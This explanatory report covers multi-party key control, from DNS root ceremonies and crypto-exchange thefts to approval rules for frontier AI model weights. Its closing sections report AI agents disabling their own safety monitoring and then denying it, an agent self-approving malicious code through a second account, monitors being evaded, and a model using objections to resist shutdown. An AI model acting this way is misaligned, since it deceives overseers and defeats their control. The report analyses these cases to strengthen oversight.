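PTI also used the ceremony to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony soon. It had added this option to its written procedures on April 7, about two weeks earlier. The policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, so PTI keeps the later ones in secure storage until they come within that limit. Producing signatures in advance reduces the need for an emergency path without creating another copy of the key. A company cannot do the same with a key that decrypts files, because decrypting the files in advance would remove their protection.

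IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now sets out what to do if the officers cannot attend:

1. PTI postpones the ceremony if the current signatures will last long enough.
2. If they won't, and time allows, the officers send in their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident packaging.
3. Otherwise, staff drill the boxes open, film the work and sign statements about what they did.
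4. Once enough officers can attend again, PTI holds an extra ceremony and gives them new deposit-box keys.

The third step shows that the operator can get around the 3-of-7 rule, because it controls the building and can drill the boxes open. The film, signed statements and damaged boxes protect the key by making secret use difficult.

If every HSM fails, the share holders can rebuild the key from a backup. If they cannot be reached, PTI creates a temporary key and publishes it. This restores signing, but every computer that checks the signatures must be updated to trust the new key, and software that updates automatically normally relies on a signature from the old key to accept a new one.

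Even a planned replacement takes two years. In the timetable from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, a new root key appeared in January 2025 and was due to start signing in October 2026, and the old key could be revoked in January 2027. PTI also prepares for problems during the change. The logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) show that on November 12 PTI signed one set of records for continuing the replacement, another for staying at the current stage and two for backing out.

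### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of its 2025 election because it had required every key holder to take part in decrypting it. Members voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee were the trustees, and each held a private key needed to decrypt the result. Under this 3-of-3 rule, no two trustees could read individual votes or learn the result early.

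It also made each trustee a blocking set. After voting closed, two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third had permanently lost the key. IACR (2025) called this an honest human mistake and announced on November 21 that it would void the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, members had been voting for a month to fill seven positions.

IACR restarted the election with the same candidates and voter list, and scheduled the new vote to run until December 20. It replaced the 3-of-3 rule with 2-of-3 and promised the trustees a written procedure to follow before and during the election. One trustee resigned, and IACR appointed a replacement.

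The association's rules do not seem to have required all three keys. The *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), in a version proposed that October, call for a committee of at least three and for at least two independent people to verify the count. A 2-of-3 rule satisfies both requirements.

Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their key during an election. About 1 election in 34 would fail under 3-of-3, compared with about 1 in 3,400 under 2-of-3. However, 2-of-3 weakens secrecy. If each trustee has a 5% chance of being dishonest or hacked, the chance that someone can read the votes rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 138. For an association's annual election, 2-of-3 may still be reasonable, particularly if the real chance of a dishonest trustee is much lower than 5%.

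A test decryption before voting opened would have caught a key that a trustee had failed to save, but it couldn't have prevented a later loss. A backup copy could have protected against that, but each trustee would have had to keep their own, because anyone with copies of all three keys could have read every vote.

### Choosing to have no recovery path

An organization can reasonably decide that losing a key is better than keeping another way to use it. The decision depends on how much harm each outcome would cause.

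Suppose that over the life of the company's key, every holder and custodian has a 5% chance of permanently losing their share. Without a recovery path, the company has a 0.97% chance of losing the key. Keeping a single sealed copy, which also has a 5% chance of being lost, reduces this risk by 0.92 percentage points but adds 2 points to the risk of theft. The copy is worth having only if losing the key would cost the company more than twice as much as having it stolen. A recovery path that requires two of three custodians reduces the risk of loss by 0.97 points and adds 0.12 points to the risk of theft. It is worth having if theft would cost less than about eight times as much as loss.

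Having no recovery path makes most sense when the organization can replace whatever the key protects. IACR could hold its election again, although this meant a month's delay and some embarrassment. A company that loses a signing key can usually create another, and its old signatures remain valid, but everyone may take a long time to trust the new key. Losing a decryption key is worse because every file that depends on it becomes unreadable. The company should have a recovery path for its master key unless it has other protected copies of the files or can do without them.

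IANA has elaborate arrangements for recovering the current root key, but it prohibits archiving retired ones. PTI keeps a replaced key for 30 days, then must destroy it at each site's next ceremony. A retired signing key has no further legitimate use, but a thief could still use it to deceive any computer that continues to trust it.

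## How have shared keys failed in practice?

Missing key holders can stop an organization from using its key, but the failures that have cost the most money were thefts in which the thieves obtained every approval the rule required.

Cryptocurrency thefts provide the best public record of such attacks. Anyone can read many wallets' approval rules on the blockchain and see the stolen money being transferred. When thieves robbed the Indian exchange WazirX in 2024, all 4.3 million users could see the loss at once, according to Kroll's *Recovering from the Unrecoverable*. The victims and their suppliers have also published detailed investigations.

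A company's internal keys differ in some ways from those of a cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges attract very capable attackers because thieves can move stolen cryptocurrency within minutes and nobody can reverse the transfer. An exchange also eventually notices that its money is gone, whereas a thief who decrypts a copy of a company's file leaves the original in place and may never be discovered. The public record leaves out most of the attacks that failed, so it shows how approval rules fail but not how often they do. Binance lost $6.3 billion in October 2026, but *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the exchange had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean hackers that year.

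The wallets at Ronin, WazirX and Bybit counted signatures from separate keys, as AWS CloudHSM does, instead of splitting one key into shares. The difference hardly affects the lessons, because none of the thieves broke the cryptography.

### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain for Axie Infinity, an online game from the company Sky Mavis. Players deposited money in a *bridge*, which paid it out when five of nine *validators* (servers that check transactions) signed a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine.

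In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked for help from Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran another validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

In March 2022, attackers got in through one Sky Mavis employee and took over the company's four validators. They used the old permission to get the fifth signature, and on March 23 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A New York Times article, republished in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), values the loss at about $540 million at the time of the theft. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity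 Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* gives a higher figure, mostly because the price of ether changed.

A different access structure would have stopped this attack. Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, which was safer but made the bridge depend on almost every validator. A compartmented rule with an upper bound would have been a better compromise. The table assumes that each validator works 90% of the time, independently of the others.

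| Rule | Outside validators needed by someone who controls Sky Mavis's four | Bridge usable |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of nine | 1 | 99.9% |
| Any six of nine | 2 | 99.2% |
| Any eight of nine | 4 | 77.5% |
| Five, counting at most two from Sky Mavis | 3 | 99.1% |

The attackers had only one outside validator, so any of the last three rules would have kept them out. Unlike 6-of-9, the upper bound also prevents Sky Mavis's four validators from blocking a withdrawal that the other five approve.

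No rule can protect a key if one party gradually gains control of an authorized set. An organization can check for this by listing every account and server that can trigger the use of a share or signing key, whoever officially holds it. At Sky Mavis, the list would have shown five validators under the company's control. An expiry date on Axie DAO's permission would have removed the fifth from its control.

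When the bridge reopened in June 2022, withdrawals of more than $10 million required signatures from 90% of validators and a seven-day review (FXStreet, 2022). Sky Mavis took less than a week to notice the theft, but a delay alone might not have helped. Sky Mavis discovered the attack because money was missing, and no money would have been missing during a delay, so someone would have had to examine the pending withdrawals.

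### WazirX: a second company that signed automatically

WazirX kept much of its customers' money in a wallet with six signing keys. WazirX employees held five, and Liminal, a custody company, held one. In a statement quoted by Invezz (2024), WazirX said a transaction typically needed signatures from three WazirX signers and then Liminal. On July 18, 2024, thieves obtained those four signatures and stole about $234 million.

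The two companies disagree about how. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* blames three compromised computers at WazirX and gives this sequence:

1. A WazirX employee tried to send a token called GALA. The employee's computer returned a signature for a different transaction. Liminal's platform rejected it, but the attacker now had the signature.
2. A second employee tried, with the same result.
3. A third employee approved a transfer of another token, but again the signature was for the attacker's transaction. This time Liminal's system added its own signature and sent the transfer to the blockchain, where it failed because the third signature did not match.
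4. The attacker submitted the malicious transaction with the three collected signatures, and Liminal's system added the fourth.

WazirX said that Liminal's interface had displayed something different from what the transaction contained, and later reported that none of its signers' computers had been compromised. According to Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist*, WazirX also argued that Liminal should have blocked the transaction because the destination address was not on the permitted list. *WazirX hack* (Roy, 2024) describes how each company then cited an outside review that cleared its own systems. These reviews do not settle the dispute, but even by Liminal's account, its system caught the first two mismatched signatures and missed the third.

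The wallet's rule was also weaker than WazirX's normal procedure. It accepted any four of the six signatures, so four WazirX employees could have moved the money without Liminal. A compartmented rule requiring Liminal and any three of the five employees would have excluded five of the 15 possible groups of four signers. But it would not have prevented the theft, because the thieves had signatures from Liminal and three employees.

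Requiring more employees to sign might have helped if Liminal is right, since the attacker would have had to compromise more computers, but not if WazirX is right, since a fourth or fifth employee would have seen the same false display. Under either account, the best chance of stopping the theft was for Liminal to refuse to sign. Liminal explained that it uses its key to give final approval once the client's signers have supplied enough valid signatures. To the extent that Liminal simply signed whatever three employees had signed, the 4-of-6 rule was 3-of-5 in practice.

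Liminal checked transactions against its policies, but it says the attacker had filled in the fields used for this check with legitimate details. The check therefore seems to have relied on a description of the transaction instead of the instructions the wallet would carry out. A second organization adds real protection only if it works out for itself what those instructions will do.

### Bybit: signers who saw a different transaction

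Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept ether in a wallet that needed signatures from three of six people. On February 21, 2025, three executives, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. Thieves then took $1.46 billion within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025).

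Bybit's signers used a website run by Safe, which made the wallet software. Bybit (2025) announced that investigators had traced the attack to a Safe developer's stolen credentials and had found no break-in at Bybit itself. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the attackers' code did:

1. It checked who was using the website and did nothing unless the person was one of Bybit's signers.
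2. When a signer approved the transfer, it saved the details and sent a different transaction to the signer's *hardware wallet*, a small device that holds a private key.
3. After the device had signed, the code put the original details back, so the next signer saw the expected transfer too.

Once the attackers had three signatures for the substituted transaction, they could submit it themselves. The transaction was labeled as a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the program that controlled the wallet. The new program gave the attackers control of the wallet and no longer required Bybit's signatures.

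Even requiring all six signers would not have prevented this, because they would all have used the same website. Requiring signers from two departments would not have helped either, unless the departments had separate ways of reading the transaction.

A stricter rule for replacing the wallet's program would have blocked this version of the attack. Bybit's wallet let the same three people send money and replace the program, so a false display could make a replacement look like a transfer. For the same reason, the company with five holders should not only apply its officer-and-executives rule to policy changes but also require more people for them than for everyday use, and make the two kinds of request look different.

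Even then, the attackers could have substituted an ordinary transfer to their own address. To prevent that too, the wallet could have blocked payments to any address outside a fixed list, with the stricter rule protecting the list. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, which would also have let hardware wallets display each request in readable form. They add that an internal service checking transactions against set policies might have prevented the theft. Like other limits on what a key is used for, this protection has to come from software or an HSM.

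### One flaw in everyone's software

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that recent attackers have targeted people and procedures instead of flaws in code. A theft in November 2026 shows that flaws in code still matter even when a key is split into shares.

Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, divided its signing key among 150 validators. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that any 100 of them together could sign and that the key changed every three days. On November 20, an attacker registered a new validator with the minimum deposit. The validator never became active, but the network still let it connect to the others. A flaw in a networking library allowed the attacker to run code on their machines and copy their shares of the key. The next day the attacker stole about $12.6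 million, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*. The signatures were valid, although Chainflip's own system had never requested them.

Sky Mavis blamed the Ronin theft on having too few validators and planned to expand from nine to more than 100, but Chainflip already had 150. If each of those 150 had an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing 100 or more would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁰. A 1% chance of a flaw in the software they all use would raise that risk to about 1%, however many validators there were.

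Running different software on different machines would help if the groups were the right size. The rule requires 100 validators to sign. If two programs each ran on 75 validators, a flaw in one would expose too few shares to sign, but a crash in one would leave too few validators working. If three programs each ran on 50, a flaw in one would expose only 50 shares, and a crash in one would still leave 100 validators working.

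The officer-and-executives rule suits this approach. If the officers use one product and the executives another, a flaw in either product alone cannot expose an authorized set, as with the earlier pair of HSMs from different manufacturers.

### Checking what a share will be used for

A shared decryption key can fail the way Bybit's wallet did. In the earlier ElGamal example, A receives the number 64 and raises it to the power of 60. Suppose an attacker has taken 64 from the company's most valuable checkpoint, but the request lists an old payroll backup as its source. A cannot tell from the number where it came from. If C and D also contribute, the attacker gets the key to the checkpoint, and the records list three approvals to open a payroll backup.

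To prevent this, the software that encrypts a file can sign a label containing the file's name and number. Each holder's device then checks the signature and displays the name before calculating anything. This stops an attacker who controls the requester's computer from passing off one file as another, but not an attacker who controls the holders' devices.

Bybit's signers had separate devices, but these may not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues show that typical devices displayed both the false and the genuine requests as long strings of code. The most important difference was that one field had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field the month before. Some hardware wallets would have shown even less. A device therefore has to describe the request in words the signer understands.

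### Approval by habit

Zhou, the last of the three to sign, later said that he had not checked the transaction on his hardware wallet, according to CertiK. The two earlier approvals, the correct web address and the familiar type of transfer had reassured him. If Liminal's account is accurate, WazirX's staff had a clearer warning, because two attempts in a row had failed before a third employee signed.

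Some losses happened even though the signers took precautions. Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost $50 million in a similar attack. Liminal notes that Radiant's signers had also run their transactions through a simulator, a program that predicts what a transaction will do.

These accounts do not measure how often approvers sign without looking, but this habit can make three approvals no safer than one. Suppose each of three approvers has a 20% chance of spotting a false request. If they check independently, they will catch 49% of false requests. If the second and third rely on the first, they will catch only 20%, and the other 80% will still have three recorded approvals.

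A company can measure how often its key holders approve false requests by sending them harmless ones and counting the approvals. For a master key that people use only a few times a year, the tests also give holders practice, since someone who rarely sees a genuine request may not recognize a false one. The tests must go through the normal system but refer to a worthless file, so that approving one by mistake reveals nothing.

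## Do these rules fit the checks on access to frontier models?

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Some developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) therefore require more than one person to approve access to the weights. The rules they have disclosed are much simpler than the officer-and-executives rule.

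### What developers have disclosed

In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied this to model weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason for needing access. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

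Anthropic's two-party approval is a 2-of-n threshold in which the person asking counts as one of the two. Anthropic may also limit who can approve, but outsiders cannot tell. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the approver only as a second employee and removed some related details for public safety. Its August report still listed two-party approval among ten security controls, according to commentary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six.

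OpenAI described a similar control in a 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party and expired after a set time. The higher security levels in the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2024, included ending one-person access to raw weights.

No frontier developer is publicly known to require approvers from separate groups before someone can access its model weights, or to split the key to those weights among several people.

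Anthropic has something like a group rule for decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve each risk report and any deployment plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This rule is a written commitment, and the policy doesn't tie it to a key.

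### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic's 2025 protections are not meant to stop what it calls sophisticated insiders, people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Everyone who can use the two-party control therefore counts as one. The control makes it harder for one of them to act alone, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop a determined insider. In 2025, Anthropic planned to improve its protection against sophisticated insiders. They were still out of scope in August 2026, when Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against them and the most capable state attackers, as ai.rud.is reports.

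The security of a two-person rule depends heavily on how many people can approve. Suppose 200 employees can request access and any of them can approve someone else's request. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of taking over each account, the chance of controlling at least two is about 60%. Now suppose the rule is compartmented, so that the approver must be one of ten people in a separate security team who cannot make requests themselves. The intruder then needs one account from each group, and the chance falls to about 8%.

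Companies also disagree with their critics about who belongs on the list. Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In an online discussion, Habryka argued that these companies' employees are not Anthropic's insiders, so Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from them. An Anthropic employee replied that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. Habryka estimated that the broader definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights, but agreed to push for clearer wording.

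Checking only authorized access is not enough to test an access structure. Ronin's attackers used a forgotten permission, and a data center technician may be able to reach a machine without being on any list of approvers.

### RAND's security levels

RAND, a US research organization, published a framework in 2024 with five security levels for model weights, each matched to a class of attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Levels 1 and 2 of the extension are close to ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds programs to detect insider threats and divides the network into separate parts. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies may need government help to reach them.

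Anthropic's policy includes an industry-wide recommendation that developers whose models could automate the work of top research teams have security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. It does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendation alone.

The levels describe which attackers a company should be able to resist but don't specify which people should have to agree, so a company has to choose its own approval rule. A RAND table of security controls for model weights includes encryption, role-based access and regular backups, but not approval by several people.

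No approval rule can protect everything of value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that know-how can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and a researcher who remembers a technique can explain it without anyone's key share.

### Why a quorum cannot approve each use

To answer a question, a server multiplies numbers that represent the question by the model's weights. It therefore keeps the weights decrypted in memory. A widely used model runs on many servers, which answer far too many questions for people to approve each one.

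Having people approve each server's start instead would still require too many approvals. If a company has 1,000 servers and each restarts once a month, its approvers would get about 33 requests a day.

A better method is for the approvers to sign a version of the server software. An HSM can then release the key to the weights, without further approval, to any server whose processor proves through *remote attestation* that it has loaded that version.

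In principle, servers could use the weights without decrypting them, much as holders can decrypt a message without recovering the key. Suppose one weight is 42, split into 60 and 83 modulo 101, and the input is 3. One server calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and the other calculates 3 × 83 = 249. The results add up to 429, which is 25 modulo 101, the same as 3 × 42.

But a neural network also performs steps that are not weighted sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The servers would have to exchange messages for each of these steps, as signers do when they multiply two secrets for an ECDSA signature. A large model repeats such steps in every layer for every word it generates, so the exchanges would make it extremely slow. The scheme would protect the weights from someone who took over one server, but it still wouldn't give a person control over each answer.

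Attackers can also misuse a model without touching its weights. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a password that gave their software access to several Anthropic models. They could reach one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, although Anthropic had not released it to the public. Anthropic found that nobody had accessed any weights, according to ai.rud.is, so requiring a quorum to access the weights would not have prevented the intrusion.

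### Six acts that a quorum could control

A quorum is more practical for acts that happen rarely and can wait. The frequencies below are rough assumptions for a large developer.

| Act | Frequency | Suitable rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research access to weights | many times a day | one approver from another group, with a time limit | approval software |
| Copying weights out of the secure network | a few times a month | one officer and two executives, none of them the requester | an HSM and network limits |
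| Opening an offline backup | once or twice a year | one officer and two executives | mathematics (a split key) |
| Signing a release | every few weeks | both officers, one executive and one outside reviewer | mathematics, if servers reject unsigned models |
| Changing the list of approvers | a few times a year | one officer, two executives and one outside holder | an HSM, and company rules on appointments |
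| Switching off monitoring | rarely | one officer and one person from another group, with a short time limit | software |

The officer-and-executives rule is a poor choice for research access. If 200 researchers each make two requests a week, the three executives have to give 800 approvals (two per request), or about 267 each. At one minute per approval, each executive would spend almost four and a half hours a week on this and would soon stop reading the requests. If each request needed only one approver, each member of a ten-person security team would handle 40 a week.

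The rule suits copying model weights out of secure systems, but a split key alone cannot enforce it. Someone who controls a server in use can read the decrypted weights from its memory without requesting a key. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes per second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than two days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The quorum would approve exceptions to the limit.

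Once a copy reaches a cloud company, the developer's five holders no longer control who can access it. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent protections, including approval controls for access.

The best use of the officer-and-executives rule is **opening a backup**. No server needs the backup in normal operation, so the key can stay split until something goes wrong. Under the earlier assumptions, the key would be unavailable for about 14 days a year, which is acceptable if the company's other copies keep working. The more backups a developer makes, as RAND recommends, the more it needs such a rule, because a thief can use any copy.

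To release a model, the approvers would sign a short fingerprint of its weights, and servers would load only models with a valid signature. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Combined with the signature, a similar check could reveal that someone had replaced the approved weights.

The board's rule is weak for this act because it accepts either officer, so executives who want to release an unsafe model can ask whichever one is more likely to agree. If each officer would independently refuse 80% of the time, at least one would approve in 36% of cases. Requiring both to approve would lower that to 4%. Letting either officer act makes sense for a backup, when the company needs someone to be available, but a release depends on the officers' judgment and can usually wait until both can take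 part.

The signature should also cover models that only employees use. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate over whether to keep all future frontier models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

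Approval for internal use has sometimes needed only one person. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a policy, retired in October, that let the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary internal use of a new model before its safety audit was complete. The officer would usually give this approval, but the audit and another approval had to follow within a reasonable time.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic turned off the biological weapons filters on the work of outside contractors who rate its models' answers, and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. ai.rud.is reports that about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse.

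Requiring more approvers might not have prevented this, since they could all have agreed to the setting without knowing that it also stopped the records. An automatic time limit would have forced someone to review the setting. The company should also let any one employee switch monitoring back on, because turning it on by mistake does much less harm than turning it off by mistake.

Secret sharing can partly enforce monitoring. The monitoring server could hold a required share of the key to the weights, so that no server could load a model while monitoring was off. But servers that had already loaded the model would keep running.

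### Who appoints the approvers?

The company's rule requires one officer and two executives, but suppose any two executives can dismiss an officer and appoint another. C and D can then replace A with someone who always agrees with them, which makes the two of them an authorized set without breaking any rule.

The number of sets that can get the key used rises from 12 to 16, because any two executives are now enough. If C is the chief executive and can act alone to replace any of the other four, C is also an authorized set. Then 19 of the 32 possible sets can get the key used, including all 16 that contain C.

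A split key slows this down. Dismissing A does not give the executives A's share, and if both officers leave without handing over their number, nobody can use the key. An approval service offers no such protection if the executives control its list of officers. But the protection from a split key doesn't last. Employment contracts may oblige officers to return company property, including their shares. Because A and B hold the same number, the executives need only one of them to pass it on to a new appointee. Even if neither officer ever passes it on improperly, both will eventually retire, and the executives will choose their successors.

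Requiring two approvers adds little protection if one can replace the other at will. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy describes as a designated member of staff, together approve risk reports. This arrangement would be weak if the chief executive could freely replace the officer. The policy partly limits this power by sending complaints about the officer's conduct to at least one board member and requiring the board to approve changes to the policy.

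If only the board can appoint or dismiss officers, C and D have to persuade a majority of directors, so the board's voting rule becomes part of the key's rule. If C and D both sit on a five-person board, they need only one more vote for a majority, so the company should exclude executives from these decisions. The arrangement also works only if the executives can't replace the directors.

The company could make a new officer wait 30 days before approving anything. During that time, it would tell all the holders and the board about the replacement, so that people could object if it was sudden. The other officer can act in the meantime, so the company should avoid replacing both at once.

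If both officers leave, the company could treat their absence as a refusal until the board appoints successors. Executives would then gain nothing by dismissing them. But the company could not use the key in the meantime, so it may need one of the emergency arrangements described earlier.

Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, companies across the industry adopt controls and monitoring that restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. These controls would be weak if the chief executive could choose everyone who operates them.

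### Should outsiders hold shares?

A holder from outside the company is harder for its executives to replace or pressure. This matters most when a few people control a model that nobody else can use. Employees at several frontier AI companies told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A rule in which executives supply two of three approvals does little to address these fears, though the fears do not prove that any executive would misuse a model.

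Outside holders also help against insider threats, because they probably don't share the manager, office or grievance that two employees planning a theft may have in common.

Adding holders can give an attacker more people to target, but the effect depends on how the rule uses them. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that each person is reachable 90% of the time and has a 5% chance of being compromised.

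| Role of the outsiders | Key usable | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 0.071% |
| One outsider must also agree | 86.6% | 0.004% |
| Any one of three outsiders must also agree | 96.1% | 0.010% |
| Any one of three outsiders can replace an officer | 97.2% | 0.164% |

Requiring an outsider's agreement in addition to the officers' makes theft harder, while letting an outsider stand in for an officer makes it easier. If a company required one particular outsider, it would be unable to use the key for about 49 days a year, so it should have several and require any one of them. But executives could then ask the outsider most likely to agree, as they could with the officers. Requiring two of three outsiders would make this harder but would cause more delay.

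Besides the risk of theft, outsiders who review requests learn what the company is doing, and an attacker could target them for that information. A dishonest outsider with a veto could also demand something in return for approval.

There are also legal difficulties. A company's directors are responsible for its decisions, but an outsider could stop them from carrying one out. The outsider might be liable for refusing a request that later proved urgent, or for approving one that caused harm. A contract would have to settle these questions in advance and state what happens if a court orders the company to act.

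Anthropic already has criteria that would suit outside holders. Under its policy, organizations that review its risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone there and should have reasons to be candid. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the reviewers, so executives cannot choose them alone.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic has separately committed to embedding independent evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal on December 15 for how governments can support their work.

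An evaluator who can inspect a model cannot stop its release unless they are also a required approver. Combining the two jobs would give the evaluator's findings more force, but it could also make the evaluator less independent, because someone who approved a release might be reluctant to report later that it was unsafe. It would be better to have one person evaluate the model and another hold the key share.

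A government that holds a share could use its veto for reasons unrelated to safety, such as punishing a company that had criticized it. If a minister can freely replace the official who holds the share, the minister effectively controls it. A government share is more defensible when a law limits the grounds for refusal and sets a deadline for a decision. The official should also be able to block a release but not start one.

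For the company in the example, outsiders are most useful for signing releases and changing the list of approvers, since both can wait a few days. They are less suited to urgent work such as restoring a service from a backup. No outsider's consent should be necessary to withdraw a dangerous model.

### Should an AI agent count as an approver?

AI models already review some work that people used to review. In 2025, Anthropic was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. A model can read every request in full without getting bored.

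Human approval can be weak by comparison. Anthropic's staff often have to approve commands before Claude runs them, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious. Most users also let Claude make code changes without asking for approval.

Anthropic also tested an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by other AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). It caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test, 98% of 46 in another and all 37 in a third. But older models wrote some of these attacks, and a newer model trying to avoid detection may be much harder to catch.

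An AI check can be an extra requirement or replace a person. In the earlier example, three people who each spot 20% of false requests catch 49% between them if they check independently. Adding an AI that catches 91% raises the figure to about 95%, and replacing one person with it raises the figure to about 94%, so keeping the third person seems to make little difference. But if an attacker finds a way to fool the AI, three people still catch 49%, while two catch only 36%.

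Agents have also misunderstood or faked permission. OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents that make such mistakes about their own permission are poor judges of whether someone else has permission.

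In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to a real software project. It then used a second account it also controlled to make the change appear approved, ai.rud.is reports. A system that counts accounts would have counted two approvers. Organizations therefore have to confirm that each approval comes from a different person, for example by requiring a physical security key that only that person carries.

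Even honest AI approvers may not be independent of each other. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they should count as a single check. If the agent making the request is a third copy, the model is in effect approving its own work. As with human approvers, the power to appoint an AI approver matters as much as its vote. Whoever can change its instructions also controls how it votes, and that may be a single administrator.

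An AI agent should therefore never fill a human seat in the officer-and-executives rule, although it can screen requests before they reach the holders. If it objects, the company could require approval from both officers and all three executives, which adds protection without giving the AI a final veto.

The AI's objection should have no effect on requests to restore monitoring, withdraw a model or shut one down. Otherwise, a model resisting human control could use its objection to delay the people trying to stop it.
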